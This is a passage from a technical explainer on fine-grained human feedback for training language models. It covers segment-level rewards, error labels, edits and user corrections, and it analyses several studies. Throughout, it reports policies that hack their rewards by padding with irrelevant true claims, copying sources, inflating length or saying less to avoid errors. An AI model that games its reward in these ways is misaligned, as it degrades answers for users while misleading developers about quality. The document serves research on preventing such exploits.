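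The researchers scored each prompt by the most toxic of four samples. The average score was 0.192 before training, 0.130 after training with the single reward, and 0.081 with sentence rewards, which also kept the text more fluent. The comparison is not perfectly controlled, because the researchers tuned each setup separately and settled on a lighter drift penalty for the sentence rewards. Perspective supplied both the reward and the final measurement, so the experiment can't show whether the policy was hacking the reward. It does show that a policy learns more efficiently when the reward arrives near its cause, but if the reward has a flaw, a policy that learns faster may well find the flaw faster too.

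### Three types of error at three sizes

In the second experiment, a small language model answered ambiguous factual questions from Wikipedia passages. Annotators read one response to each question and marked three types of error, which Wu and colleagues scored at different granularities:

- irrelevance, repetition or incoherence, for each clause (any stretch of text between commas or semicolons)
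- false or unverifiable statements, for each sentence
- missing information, for the whole response

Each type had its own reward model. The relevance and factuality models are classifiers that output +1 for a segment without an error and −1 for a segment with one. The completeness model gives the whole response a score. The reward for the token at position $t$ combines all three:

$$r_t = \sum_{k}\sum_{j} \mathbb{1}(t = T^k_j)\, w_k R_k(x,y,j) \;-\; \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

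$k$ is the type of error, and $j$ is a segment whose size depends on $k$. $T^k_j$ is the position of the segment's last token. The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 at that position and 0 elsewhere, so each segment's reward is given at its last token. The last term is the usual drift penalty, calculated for each token. The weights $w_k$ were 0.3 for relevance, 0.5 for factuality and 0.3 for completeness.

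Applied to three sentences of the bleach answer, and assuming that both classifiers are right, the formula gives these rewards:

| Sentence in response A | Relevance (0.3 per clause) | Factuality (0.5 per sentence) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Mix one part bleach with ten parts water, brush it into the grout, leave it for ten minutes and rinse." | +0.9 | +0.5 | +1.4 |
| "Use hot water, because heat makes bleach stronger." | +0.6 | −0.5 | +0.1 |
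| "What a great question!" | −0.3 | +0.5 | +0.2 |

Replacing the hot-water sentence with a true one of the same form would raise the reward for that part of the response from 0.1 to 1.1. The reward for the mixing instructions would stay at 1.4.

### Labels against preferences on the same task

The same annotators also compared four responses to each question in pairs, taking into account every error they could find. Wu and colleagues trained a conventional reward model on these comparisons and used it to train a second policy from the same starting point.

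Preference training made the answers more factual but less relevant and more repetitive. On the test set, the share of sentences without a factual error rose from 74.9% to 78.1%, while the share of clauses without a relevance error fell from 51.3% to 48.2%. Training on labels raised factuality to 81.6% and left relevance at 51.3%. These percentages favour the policy trained on labels, because they come from the reward models used to train it. But annotators who marked errors in the answers to 200 test questions also found that preference training increased irrelevance and that training on labels did not.

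One question was who was prime minister of Canada in 1920, when the office changed hands. Both policies correctly named Robert Borden and Arthur Meighen. The policy trained on preferences also listed the years Meighen had led his party.

One would expect this pattern if accuracy had hidden padding, but the study did not test that explanation directly. The labels also only stopped relevance from getting worse. When annotators compared overall quality, they preferred the policy trained on labels in 30.5% of cases and the one trained on preferences in 24.5%, with ties in the rest. The lead is modest, although the preference policy had trained on this kind of judgement.

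Annotators spent about six minutes on a question whether they labelled one response or compared four. Labelling also added little time in a later study, *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025), which used marked passages to direct rewrites. Its annotators took 419 seconds to compare two long answers about documents, and 455 seconds to compare them and also mark the passages they liked or disliked, with reasons, so most of the time evidently goes into reading.

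Wu and colleagues also report that the completeness model picked the better response in 70.9% of pairs, compared with 57.2% for the model of overall preference and 50% for guessing. They take this as a sign that people judge one specific quality more consistently than quality in general. That may be true, but the two models were tested on different pairs. People chose the better response in the overall preference pairs, while an automatic procedure ranked the completeness pairs by how well the source sentences each response drew on matched those behind an annotator's corrected answer. A computed ranking is likely to be easier to predict than a person's choice, whatever the feedback format.

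### Training with one type missing

The most useful result for reward hacking comes from an experiment in which Wu and colleagues removed one of the three reward models at a time and trained the policy on the other two. Except for length, the figures below are the reward models' scores on a development set. The score from the removed model is the most trustworthy figure in its row, because the policy was not trained against that model.

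| Rewards used in training | Clauses without a relevance error | Sentences without a factual error | Completeness score | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 51.4% | 73.5% | 0.07 | 97 |
| All three | 51.6% | 82.5% | 0.27 | 102 |
| No relevance reward | 24.9% | 77.1% | 0.74 | 179 |
| No factuality reward | 71.6% | 64.0% | −0.18 | 78 |
| No completeness reward | 56.5% | 79.9% | 0.12 | 94 |

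Without the relevance reward, the policy copied large parts of the source passages into its answers, and the average answer came close to the 200-token limit. With no penalty for irrelevance, the formula adds 0.5 for every extra sentence without a factual error, and copying from the source is the safest way to produce one. Copying also nearly tripled the completeness score, while the answers' overlap with human-written ones fell.

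The policy trained without the factuality reward answered directly, stopped using the passages and made things up. Asked what it cost to raise the wrecked cruise ship Costa Concordia, it answered about $2 billion, which according to the source was the cost of the entire disaster, including compensation and scrapping. The policy trained without the relevance reward gave the $2 billion figure correctly, but only after recounting the accident and the salvage, and then repeated it. The policy trained without the completeness reward described the ship's class and owner but did not explain the disaster.

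In each case, the policy committed more of the fault that no longer had a label. An error scheme therefore protects only against the faults it labels. This one covers padding and falsehood, but it has no label for an overconfident tone, and it would count flattery only if annotators treated compliments as irrelevant.

Larger models show the same pattern. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to write long factual answers. Other models broke each response into $T$ claims and used web searches to find how many, $F$, the evidence supported. The response then received a single reward:

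$$\frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+F) + \mu \cdot \mathbb{1}(\text{a judge prefers the response to the original model's})$$

The first term rewards accuracy, the second detail, and the third relevance and general quality. With the first term alone, the share of supported claims rose from 45% to about 70%, but GPT-4o preferred the new answers over those of the original model only 43.5% of the time. Adding the reward for detail improved both accuracy and detail, but the win rate fell to 36.9% because the model was adding true statements that had little to do with the question. In an early experiment, a model asked who Leon Wildes was answered that he was an immigration attorney, then recited facts about immigration law. Combining the accuracy and relevance terms raised the win rate to 54.4% and kept nearly all of the gain in accuracy.

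No person labelled these claims, and the reward contained no information about where in the response an error occurred. The result therefore supports the argument for separating error types but does not test the argument for marking their location.

In a later reproduction, *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) retrained a common base model with five factuality methods, including this one. They found that the relevance term did not stop the reward from rising with the number of true but irrelevant claims, because the accuracy term outweighed it. Such claims appeared in 36% of this method's biographies. However, the range was 36% to 46% across all the methods that produced long biographies, so the reproduction does not show that this reward made padding more common. The reproduction also used a tenth of the original training steps.

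If a reward penalises errors but doesn't require a full answer, the easiest way to exploit it is to say very little. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that a model in factuality training learned to avoid errors by giving brief, uninformative answers. In the comparison by Amatya and colleagues, the method with the most accurate biographies averaged 0.4 supported claims per response. That method's reward came from short questions with short answers, and the policy still answered briefly when asked for a biography.

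### Choosing the weights

Labelling every important fault doesn't settle how much each one should count. In the bleach example, including "What a great question!" earns 0.2 more than leaving it out. The labels mark the sentence as irrelevant, but the rewards are added together, and the reward for containing no factual error is larger than the penalty for irrelevance. With a relevance weight above 0.5, including the sentence would lower the total reward.

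This arithmetic uses an invented example, and Wu and colleagues did not see such padding grow out of control. With all three rewards, average length grew only from 97 to 102. They had also left sentences with only a relevance error out of the factuality model's training, so its score for a compliment could be positive or negative. But small changes to the weights had large effects. Raising the relevance weight from 0.3 to 0.4 cut average length on the test set from 99 to 75 and the share of sentences without a factual error from 81.6% to 76.0%. Lowering the weight to 0.2 raised length to 110 and that share to 86.0%, but only 42.5% of clauses were free of relevance errors.

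The researchers point out that a developer could adjust the weights on the rewards to offer short answers to some users and thorough ones to others. This is an advantage over a single preference score, which has no separate weights to adjust. But the annotators never said how many irrelevant clauses are as bad as one false sentence, a trade-off they would have made themselves if they had compared whole responses. Instead, the researchers searched over combinations of weights and chose one at which all three rewards rose during training.

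A poor choice of weights can bring an exploit back. When Chen and colleagues raised the weight on detail from 0.01 to 0.1 and kept the relevance term, the number of supported claims per response rose from 33 to 44, but the win rate fell from 51.8% to 45.7%. They concluded that the reward hacking had returned in a milder form. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA* describes the same trade-off, in which a reward for making more claims corrected overly brief answers but raised the risk of false claims.

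### Segment rewards for general assistants

A fixed list of three error types works better for questions with source passages than for the range of requests a general assistant receives. Much recent work is therefore on getting rewards for segments without asking people to label them.

One approach infers segment scores from ordinary comparisons. In *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model*, Yin, Yang and colleagues (2025) split a response wherever the next token was hard to predict, often at the start of a new phrase. They trained a reward model to score each segment by fitting the average score to the recorded choices with the Bradley-Terry loss. They then trained Phi-3-mini, a 3.8-billion-parameter assistant, with rewards for units of different sizes, and had a GPT-4 model compare its answers with a reference model's. The length-controlled win rate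 in the table corrects for the judge's bias towards long answers.

| Unit that receives a reward | Win rate | Length-controlled win rate | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole response | 29.1% | 27.1% | 2,164 |
| Sentence | 32.9% | 25.6% | 2,626 |
| Phrase-like segment | 34.5% | 31.1% | 2,257 |
| Token | 26.5% | 27.8% | 1,940 |

Sentence rewards seem to have encouraged the policy to exploit answer length. They improved the raw win rate, but answers became about a fifth longer and the length-controlled win rate fell below that of ordinary training. Phrase-like segments did better on both measures with little extra length. In one example from Yin and colleagues, the segment model also gave low rewards to a sentence that the policy kept repeating, though one example is weak evidence. Finer feedback was not reliably better, since token rewards barely improved on whole-response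 rewards on one measure and did worse on the other.

*Sentence-level Reward Model can Generalize Better for Aligning LLM from Human Preference* (2025) also trains its reward model on choices between whole responses, but combines the sentence scores with learned weights instead of a plain average. The model beat a response-level model by 2.7% on RewardBench, which tests how well reward models rank responses but does not measure what a policy does to earn the reward.

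These methods can place the reward more accurately, but they add no information about why an annotator preferred a response, so a segment model can still learn to reward flattery.

A model can also supply the labels. In *On-Policy Self-Alignment with Fine-grained Knowledge Feedback for Hallucination Mitigation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024), the policy breaks its own response into statements, checks each against Wikipedia and rates how informative it is. The study is a fairly direct test of granularity because it compares giving this feedback as one reward per response, per sentence or per statement. Averaged over three datasets, the accuracy of a Llama model's statements rose from 63.9% before training to 64.7% with response rewards, 66.9% with sentence rewards and 68.6% with statement rewards. The three reward types ranked the same way for a Qwen model, whose accuracy rose from 63.8%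 to 66.8% with statement rewards.

Some of the Qwen model's gain came from answering less often. It responded to 73% of biography requests before training, 65% after training with response rewards and 59% after training with statement rewards. The researchers had included the informativeness rating to prevent refusals and very short answers, but it did not prevent this drop.

The comparison by Amatya and colleagues is less encouraging. One of their five methods, FactAlign, trains on labels for both individual sentences and whole responses, all supplied by an automatic fact-checker. FactAlign's released model improved on its own base model. But when the researchers used the method to train the comparison's common base model, the share of claims in its biographies that web searches supported fell from 35.1% to 34.3%. They used lighter training than the original work and trained each method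 only once, so the result does not rule out a benefit, but it suggests that earlier gains depended on more than the size of the labelled unit.

### Boundaries, omissions and the wrong labels

When two annotators labelled the same 300 examples for Wu and colleagues, they seldom marked exactly the same stretches of text. They agreed much more often on whether a clause was irrelevant (83%), whether a sentence contained a factual error (92%) and whether a response was complete (85%), so the researchers scored clauses and sentences instead of the exact words marked. The percentages include agreement by chance and come from 15 annotators the researchers selected from about 70 candidates.

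CH-Wang and colleagues found that annotators agreed moderately on which response was better (a kappa of 0.47, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), but negligibly on which exact passages to mark and why. They point out that nobody had asked the annotators to mark every fault, so one person might have accepted the marks that another made. That is a fair defence when the marks serve as suggestions for a rewrite. Incomplete marking would be a problem for a classifier like the ones in the question-answering study, which treat unmarked text as free of errors, because every skipped fault would count as an example of good writing.

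Faults that belong to no single segment, such as omissions, are still a problem for this format. Wu and colleagues judged completeness by comparing whole responses, because earlier research had found comparisons more reliable than error labels for whole texts. Their annotators could also check responses against source passages and a human-written answer, which made omissions easier to find.

The choice of labels can also be wrong from the start. *Beyond Thumbs Up/Down* (Collins, Kim and colleagues, 2024) used about 5,000 generated images that people had rated for overall satisfaction. Models then scored each image on up to 12 attributes, such as whether it looked distorted and whether it showed the objects in the prompt. A reward model that first predicted the attributes and then combined them predicted people's ratings less well than one trained directly on the overall ratings. When people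 compared the images that each reward model favoured, they chose each model's images about equally often (25.6% for overall ratings and 24.9% for attributes) and were unsure about the rest.

To find out what had gone wrong in the first test, the researchers replaced the human ratings with an artificial rule that called an image good or bad according to three attributes: whether it was photorealistic, visually compelling and chaotic. A reward model with labels for those three attributes now did better than one that saw only the final verdict. Adding labels for other attributes made little difference, but accuracy dropped sharply when the labels covered only attributes that the rule did not use. The researchers knew which attributes mattered in this test because they had written the rule. In the first test they had to guess what people cared about, as the designer of any error scheme for an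 assistant must. The labels described whole images and came from models, so the study does not test what a person's marks on a passage of text would do. The researchers also combined the attributes with a simple weighted sum, which may not match how people form an opinion.

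## The case for having annotators correct the response

Developers who ask for corrections do not have to decide in advance which attributes of a response matter, because the annotator rewrites whatever is wrong. Supporters of the format also expect it to reduce reward hacking, because the original and edited versions differ only where the annotator made a change.

Suppose an annotator corrects response A in the bleach example by changing only one sentence, to "Use cold water, because heat weakens bleach." The original and corrected versions are almost the same length, so this pair cannot teach a reward model to score longer answers higher.

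The same pair also cannot remove a reward model's preference for long answers. In the earlier example of a reward that gave 1.0 for accuracy and 0.3 for every hundred words, pairs that differ only in accuracy carry no information about the 0.3. If the reward model has already learned to favor length from other data, a thousand such corrections will leave that preference roughly unchanged, although a larger weight on accuracy would reduce the relative benefit of padding.

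A correction also supplies the right answer, which a comparison or a label may not. In an example from Yu and colleagues, annotators can rank two descriptions of a photograph that both misread a clock, but the ranking does not reveal the correct time. Yu and colleagues also object that earlier work, which marked the inaccurate parts of a description and trained against them, taught the model what to avoid but not what to write instead.

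### Corrections to image descriptions

Yu and colleagues asked annotators to correct hallucinations (statements the image did not support) in about 1,400 responses from Muffin, a model that answers questions about images. The corrected responses averaged 64 words and 2.65 corrected segments. About 41% of the corrections concerned objects, and most of the rest positions, numbers and attributes such as colour.

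Because standard DPO gives every token the same weight, a few corrected words have little influence on the score of a long response. The researchers therefore gave the corrected tokens more weight. They replaced the log-probability of a response in the DPO formula with

$$\frac{1}{N}\Big[\sum_{y_i \in y_u} \log p(y_i \mid x, y_{<i}) \;+\; \gamma \sum_{y_i \in y_c} \log p(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})\Big], \qquad N = |y_u| + \gamma\,|y_c|,$$

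where $y_u$ is the set of unchanged tokens, $y_c$ is the set of corrected ones and $\gamma$ is the extra weight, which they set to 5. Dividing by $N$ stops the length of a response from affecting its score. In a response with 60 unchanged tokens and 4 corrected ones, the corrected tokens would normally make up 6% of the total weight (4 out of 64). With $\gamma = 5$ they make up 25% (20 out of 80).

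Human annotators then checked the answers to 146 prompts for hallucinations. Yu and colleagues had also trained the model on an existing set of human-written answers to questions about images, and they tested that step separately.

| Training | Responses with a false object | Responses with any hallucination |
|---|---|---|
| None (Muffin) | 33.6% | 74.7% |
| Question-answering data only | 34.3% | 65.1% |
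| With corrections, ordinary DPO | 21.9% | 57.5% |
| With corrections, weighted DPO | 21.9% | 55.5% |

The study's best-known result, a 34.8% fall in hallucinations, comes from the first column of figures. The share of responses with any hallucination fell by about a quarter, and half of that fall came from the question-answering data alone. The improvement on objects came entirely from the corrections, since the question-answering data had no effect there. The weighting made little difference, as it left the figure for objects unchanged, and two percentage points on 146 prompts is three responses.

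The corrections also seemed to be an efficient use of annotation. A model trained on 200 of them hallucinated about as often as one trained on 2,200 rankings from LLaVA-RLHF, another project on the same problem. The two datasets came from different projects and differ in more than format, but an elevenfold difference in size is hard to dismiss.

None of these figures measures reward hacking. Yu and colleagues argue that corrections prevent it because they exclude incidental differences, but they did not compare the exploits that appear in policies trained on corrections with those in policies trained on rankings. Their closest test was whether models report objects that usually go with a scene, such as a person in a street, when those objects are absent. The trained model hallucinated common objects 1.7 percentage points more often in scenes where one would expect them than it did in general.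 The increase was 5.0 points for GPT-4V and 9.2 for LLaVA-1.5, another open model. The trained model evidently relied less on a coincidence in its data, but the test did not include Muffin before training, so it can't show how much the corrections contributed.

### From an edit to a reward for each token

A correction also shows where the fault was, and a reward model can use that information. Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Large Language Models via Fine-grained Supervision*, derived a reward for each token from pairs of original and edited text. Their reward model gives every token a reward $r_t$ and scores a response by the average. Let the edited response $y_w$ have $T_w$ tokens and the original $y_l$ have $T_l$. Call the tokens they share $U$, the tokens that appear only in the edited version $C_w$, and those that appear only in the original $C_l$. If a shared token earns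 the same reward in both versions, the difference between the two scores is

$$R(y_w) - R(y_l) = \Big(\frac{1}{T_w} - \frac{1}{T_l}\Big)\sum_{t \in U} r_t \;+\; \frac{1}{T_w}\sum_{t \in C_w} r_t \;-\; \frac{1}{T_l}\sum_{t \in C_l} r_t .$$

When the two versions are equally long, the first term is zero, and the Bradley-Terry loss becomes

$$-\log \sigma\Big(\frac{1}{T_w}\sum_{t \in C_w} r_t - \frac{1}{T_l}\sum_{t \in C_l} r_t\Big).$$

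Minimising this loss raises the rewards of tokens the editor added, lowers the rewards of those the editor removed, and leaves the rest unchanged. Reinforcement learning then gives the policy a reward at each token instead of a single reward at the end.

Both assumptions are only approximately true. The reward for a token depends on the text before it, so an early edit can change the reward of everything that follows. Edits also change the length of a response. If an editor adds a 20-token safety warning to an 80-token answer, each of the 80 shared tokens has a weight of $1/100 - 1/80 = -0.0025$, unless the developer drops the first term. Their combined weight is −0.2, equal in size to that of the 20 new tokens. Training would then lower the reward for correct instructions because a warning was missing after them. Deleting a padded paragraph instead raises the reward of whatever remains,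 which is closer to what the editor meant. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they have no rigorous proof that their way of allocating the reward works.

The researchers had a model, Claude-2, edit the rejected responses in an existing preference dataset. They left out the originally preferred responses so that both methods had the same number of pairs. They then trained LLaMA-7B, a small open model, and had Claude compare its answers with those of Davinci003, an older OpenAI model.

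| Training data and reward | Win rate against Davinci003 |
|---|---|
| Ordinary comparisons, one reward per response | 46.5% ± 1.8 |
| Edited pairs, one reward per response | 51.2% ± 1.8 |
| Edited pairs, one reward per token | 51.6% ± 1.8 |

Training on the edited pairs improved the win rate by 4.7 percentage points. The token rewards added another 0.4 points, well within the margin of error, but cut reinforcement learning time from four hours to two.

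However, the winning responses now also contained text from Claude-2, a much stronger model than the one in training, and Claude judged the results. Some of the gain may come from Claude's knowledge, or from a judge biased towards its own style, rather than the change in format. The reward model trained on edits also identified the better response 85.2% of the time, compared with 58.2% for the one trained on comparisons. This could mean that edits are clearer feedback. But if Claude-2 uses certain words often, those words will be more common in the winners than in the losers throughout the dataset, and a reward model can score well by recognising them. The study did not test for this.

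Even the example that Xu and colleagues use to illustrate a minimal edit contains more than one change. A response lists iron as one of the three most abundant elements in the Earth's crust, and the editor replaces it with aluminium. The editor then also has to replace the 18-word sentence explaining iron's importance with one about aluminium, which has 27 words. A misspelling of "rocks" as "ricks" remains in both versions, so it does not affect the comparison between them.

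### Marking passages for a model to rewrite

Editing tires people, which is one reason to have a model do it. CH-Wang and colleagues divided the labour differently from Xu and colleagues. People marked the passages they disliked and gave their reasons, and the assistant that had written the response then rewrote those passages one at a time, from left to right. This produces an *improvement chain*, a series of versions that each differ from the last by one targeted revision. Each version is preferred to the one before it, so a response with five disliked passages yields five preference pairs.

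In the bleach answer, an annotator might first delete the compliment, then correct the sentence about hot water, then cut the closing paragraph. The versions before and after each edit would form a pair that differs by one fault. A single corrected version would make all three changes at once, so a reward model could not learn from that pair alone whether the flattery, the falsehood or the padding had made the original worse.

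The researchers collected 277 chains, with 1,303 steps in total, for long answers that Llama-3.1-8B wrote about reviews, news stories, Wikipedia pages and research papers. They then trained the same model on different kinds of pairs and had people and GPT-4 compare the results. The table gives Elo ratings, which summarise many head-to-head comparisons in one number.

| Pairs used in training | Number of pairs | Elo, human judges | Elo, GPT-4 judge |
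|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0 | 1383 | 1355 |
| Two separate responses, compared by people | 277 | 1465 | 1376 |
| Original and first edit | 277 | 1525 | 1435 |
| Original and complete rewrite | 277 | 1612 | 1617 |
| Neighbouring steps, a sample | 277 | 1620 | 1602 |
| Neighbouring steps, all | 1,303 | 1634 | 1629 |

In the human ratings, the full set of steps leads ordinary comparisons by 169 points, so people would be expected to prefer its answers about 73% of the time. But those ratings come from 263 judgements of answers to 40 prompts, and the 95% confidence interval for the lead runs from 4 to 247 points. The lead was larger and much more certain in the ratings from the GPT-4 judge, which made 2,898 comparisons. Both sets of ratings measure answer quality, and the study did not look for reward hacking.

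It is also unclear whether the improvement came from keeping the edits small. Complete rewrites, which differ from the original in many places, did nearly as well as the full set of single steps, and the gap was not statistically significant. Pairs with only the first edit did worse than complete rewrites, clearly so when GPT-4 was the judge. This may be because the first disliked passage tends to come early, so those pairs contain few corrections to later text. The results support rewriting with human guidance more clearly than they support keeping each edit minimal.

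Marking the passages added only 9% to the time annotators spent comparing two answers, and each item yields about ten pairs instead of one. But annotators hardly agreed on which passages to mark (see the previous section), so two of them would usually have produced different chains from the same response.

CH-Wang and colleagues also caution that a half-revised response may be worse than both the original and the finished rewrite, for instance if only its first half has the new tone. Training would still treat it as an improvement on the previous version.

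### Training on nearly identical pairs

When CH-Wang and colleagues used ordinary DPO on neighbouring steps of their chains, training sometimes collapsed and the model's output degenerated. The similarity meant to make corrected pairs informative can also make them hard to learn from.

DPO rewards the policy for widening the gap in log-probability between the preferred and the rejected response, and the gap can widen while both become less likely. Suppose the policy and the reference model both start by giving each response a log-probability of −50. After some training, the policy gives the preferred response −52, making it about seven times less likely than before, and the rejected one −56, making it about 400 times less likely. With $\beta = 0.1$, the DPO loss has still improved from 0.69 to 0.51. The lost probability has gone to other responses, which no annotator has judged.

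Researchers call this *likelihood displacement*. In *DPO-Shift* (2025), both the preferred and the rejected responses became much less likely after DPO, even for prompts that the model had not trained on. The usual explanation is that a model represents similar responses in similar ways, so lowering the probability of one also lowers the other's. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) examined how a training step affects responses outside the training pair. The step hardly affected an unrelated response, but it did affect closely related ones, such as a copy of the preferred response with a few synonyms and changes in punctuation.

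Small edits are not necessarily harmful. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) cites controlled experiments by Pal and colleagues in which pairs with few edited words caused the problem, but found that the number of edited words did not predict it in more general settings. The similarity between the model's internal representations of the two responses was a better predictor. When Yu and colleagues also used ordinary DPO on their corrections to image descriptions, hallucinations still fell substantially.

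Other loss functions can avoid the collapse. CH-Wang and colleagues tried four and used separate validation data to choose among them. The variant APO-down performed best for every kind of edited pair, while ordinary DPO performed best only for comparisons of separate responses. A developer who switches from comparisons to corrections may therefore also have to change the training algorithm.

### What editors leave in and what they add

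The argument for corrections assumes that the editor changes everything that is wrong and nothing else. *HelpSteer3* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption while collecting more than 14,000 edited responses to general requests. One group of annotators wrote feedback on each response, and a second group edited the response to follow the feedback.

In the early rounds, many editors ignored the feedback and made the changes they thought were needed. When the researchers inspected samples of these disagreements, they found that the feedback writers were right much more often than the editors. Wang and colleagues suspect that incentives were the cause. An editor who admits that a response has a serious fault has to fix it, while a feedback writer can point it out without any extra work.

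The unsatisfactory edits also shortened responses by 122 characters on average, while satisfactory edits of the same responses lengthened them by 33. The researchers point out that deleting text takes less effort than writing it. If a developer trained on the unsatisfactory edits, the correction format would make the editors' wish to save time look like a preference for brevity.

One of their examples concerns an answer about destination weddings. The feedback was that a bullet point on "unique experiences" was too generic. A good edit removed only that point. A bad edit also dropped a point about the local economy, added remarks about vendors' prices, and ended with a new paragraph on getting legally married at home first. Pairing the bad edit with the original answer would be nearly as ambiguous as an ordinary comparison.

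Even careful edits can consistently make responses longer or shorter. Edited answers to programming questions were 782 characters longer than the originals on average, probably because the editors added comments, explanations and code for unusual cases. A reward model trained on pairs of original and edited answers could learn to give code higher scores for being thorough, or just for being long.

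Wang and colleagues then trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to imitate the human editors, so that it could revise another model's answers before a user saw them. It returned about 30% of responses unchanged, even when the feedback described clear faults. Human editors keep most of the original text, so a model that copies everything predicts most of the tokens correctly and gets a low training loss. This shortcut resembles reward hacking, although the model learned it through imitation, without a reward.

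To stop the copying, the researchers trained a reward model on pairs in which a good edit beat either an unchanged response or a bad edit, and used it for further training. Plain copying disappeared, and average answers grew from 2,284 to 2,614 characters. The score on Arena Hard, a benchmark of difficult requests, rose from 86.4 to 87.0, within the margin of error. On AlpacaEval, which has easier requests and corrects for length, the score fell from 64.4 to 62.8. Extra length may therefore be part of what replaced the copying.

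Other faults are hard to correct under any instructions. A missing warning has no words to edit, so the annotator must notice the gap and write something new. Yu and colleagues asked their annotators to correct false statements about an image, so an object the description omitted would be missing from both the original and the corrected version. Framing can also mislead without any false statement. An answer about a medicine might describe its benefits for five sentences and mention a serious side effect in the last clause, and an annotator checking facts would have nothing to change.

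Some responses are too poor to be worth editing. Wang and colleagues left out responses that most annotators had rated as not helpful, because these would have needed a complete rewrite. This is a sensible way to save effort, but it leaves few examples of the worst answers in the edited data. A developer who collected only corrections would need another way to teach the model that those answers are bad.

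### Saying less

An annotator can correct a false detail by replacing or deleting it. If a description mentions a red bicycle and the bicycle is blue, changing the colour gives the model a true statement to learn. Deleting the bicycle also makes the description accurate, but it teaches the model that leaving things out is better than getting them wrong, which the model can exploit by making fewer claims.

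Long, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured this exploit directly in *Beyond Saying Less*. They trained Qwen2.5-VL, a 7-billion-parameter model, to describe images, and based the rewards on labels showing which of 160 kinds of object each image contained. A larger model made the labels, and people checked samples. Two common reinforcement learning algorithms that treated each response as a unit, GRPO and DAPO, made the descriptions more faithful. But the average number of facts in a detailed description fell from 41.6 to 31.7 with GRPO and to 24.3 with DAPO.

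Long and colleagues attribute the fall to two features of the training. Many true statements received no reward because the labels did not cover them, and a penalty for one false object applied to the whole response, including its correct statements. In a run that penalised only the hallucination rate, that rate dropped to 4%, but the share of visible objects that the model mentioned also fell sharply. Rewarding a combination of accuracy and coverage, still with one score per response, raised coverage but also raised the hallucination rate to 17%.

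Their solution gives each part of a sentence its own reward. A part that mentions any absent object gets −1, a part that names a new object that is present gets +1, and a part that mentions no object gets −0.1, to discourage vague filler. With these rewards, the descriptions were more faithful than the original model's and about as rich in facts. A developer can apply the same principle to corrections by penalising only the text the annotator changed.

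Preference training on a fixed set of pairs did not always have this effect. Long and colleagues scored captions by the harmonic mean of accuracy and coverage, which is low if either is low. On one benchmark, the starting model scored 76.5, the model trained with ordinary DPO scored 77.7, and the model trained with a variant called OPA-DPO scored 67.8. The pairs came from automatic annotation, so the experiment shows how the exploit arises but not how often human corrections would cause it.

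Yu and colleagues, who used human corrections, got mixed results. After training, their model's score for detailed description fell from 79.7 to 75.3 on one benchmark, while its score for informativeness rose from 33.4 to 40.0 on another. GPT-4 scored both benchmarks. In one example, the trained model accurately described a photograph of a dog watching television in two sentences. LLaVA-RLHF's description was much longer but included two people who were not in the photograph. A model can give shorter descriptions without being evasive, so a developer needs to measure how many true details it gives as well as how many false ones.

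### Edits by ordinary users

People who use an assistant to write emails or code often edit the result before using it. These corrections cost the developer nothing and show how the assistant performs on real requests. The people making them also have a reason to get the text right.

*Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao, Taymanov and colleagues, 2024) used such edits to adapt an assistant without retraining it. The system counts the tokens the user inserted, deleted or replaced. If the count is large, a language model writes a short description of the preference that would explain the edits, such as "bullet points, brief". The system stores that description and adds it to the assistant's instructions when a similar document comes up later. If the user changed little, the system treats its current description as correct. In tests on summaries and emails,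 this approach reduced editing more than the alternatives did.

GPT-4 played the user in those tests. When asked to edit a response directly, it always made changes, even if the response already met the preference it had been given, so the researchers had to add a first step in which GPT-4 decided whether any edit was necessary. Real users in a hurry tend to do the opposite, leaving a response unedited even when it needs changes.

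Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, show that one edit can train a model in three ways:

- The model can imitate the edited text. This works best if users fix everything, because an edit that only partly improves a response still contains faults for the model to copy.
- The model can learn to prefer the edited text to the original, which requires only that the edit made the response better.
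- A second model can learn to predict how much editing a response will need, and reinforcement learning can then minimise that cost.

The best method depends on the conditions, so Misra and colleagues train several policies and have the system try them on users, gradually favouring the one whose responses need the least editing. On versions of the tasks from Gao and colleagues, again with simulated users, this combination outperformed any single method.

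The amount of editing is a poor measure of how serious a fault is. In the bleach answer, correcting the sentence about hot water means replacing two words and deleting a third, while deleting the padding in the second paragraph removes 32 words. A policy trained to minimise the amount of editing would learn to treat the padding as about ten times as bad as the falsehood. It might also learn to keep its answers short, since users have less to change in a short answer unless they add what is missing.

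Misra and colleagues prove their results under an assumption about how users edit. Let $q(y' \mid x, y)$ be the probability that a user turns response $y$ into $y'$, and let $\pi_\star$ be the ideal policy. They assume that

$$\frac{q(y' \mid x, y)}{q(y \mid x, y')} = \frac{\pi_\star(y' \mid x)}{\pi_\star(y \mid x)},$$

which means that users are more likely to turn a worse response into a better one than the reverse. Under this assumption, pairs of original and edited responses follow the Bradley-Terry model, which justifies training on them as preferences.

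But the ideal policy here minimises expected editing, apart from the usual penalty for drift. "Better" therefore means closer to what users would leave unchanged, which is the human reward $R^{\text{human}}$, not the ideal reward $R^{*}$. A response that a user accepts without changes counts as zero editing, whether the user checked it carefully or only glanced at it. Users who believe that heat makes bleach stronger may even add the false sentence to answers that recommend cold water.

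## The case for asking annotators for reasons or criteria

An annotator could choose response B in the bleach example without spotting the false sentence about hot water, since someone tossing a coin would choose B half the time. If the annotator also writes "heat weakens bleach", a developer knows that the choice was not based on the toothbrush or the length, and can try to keep training from rewarding either.

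Annotators can give their reasons in a critique after reading a response. Alternatively, someone can write a *rubric* in advance, which lists the criteria a good response should meet.

### Right choices for the wrong reasons

Some reward models, called *generative reward models*, write a critique of two responses before choosing between them. Their critiques are often poor even when their choices are right.

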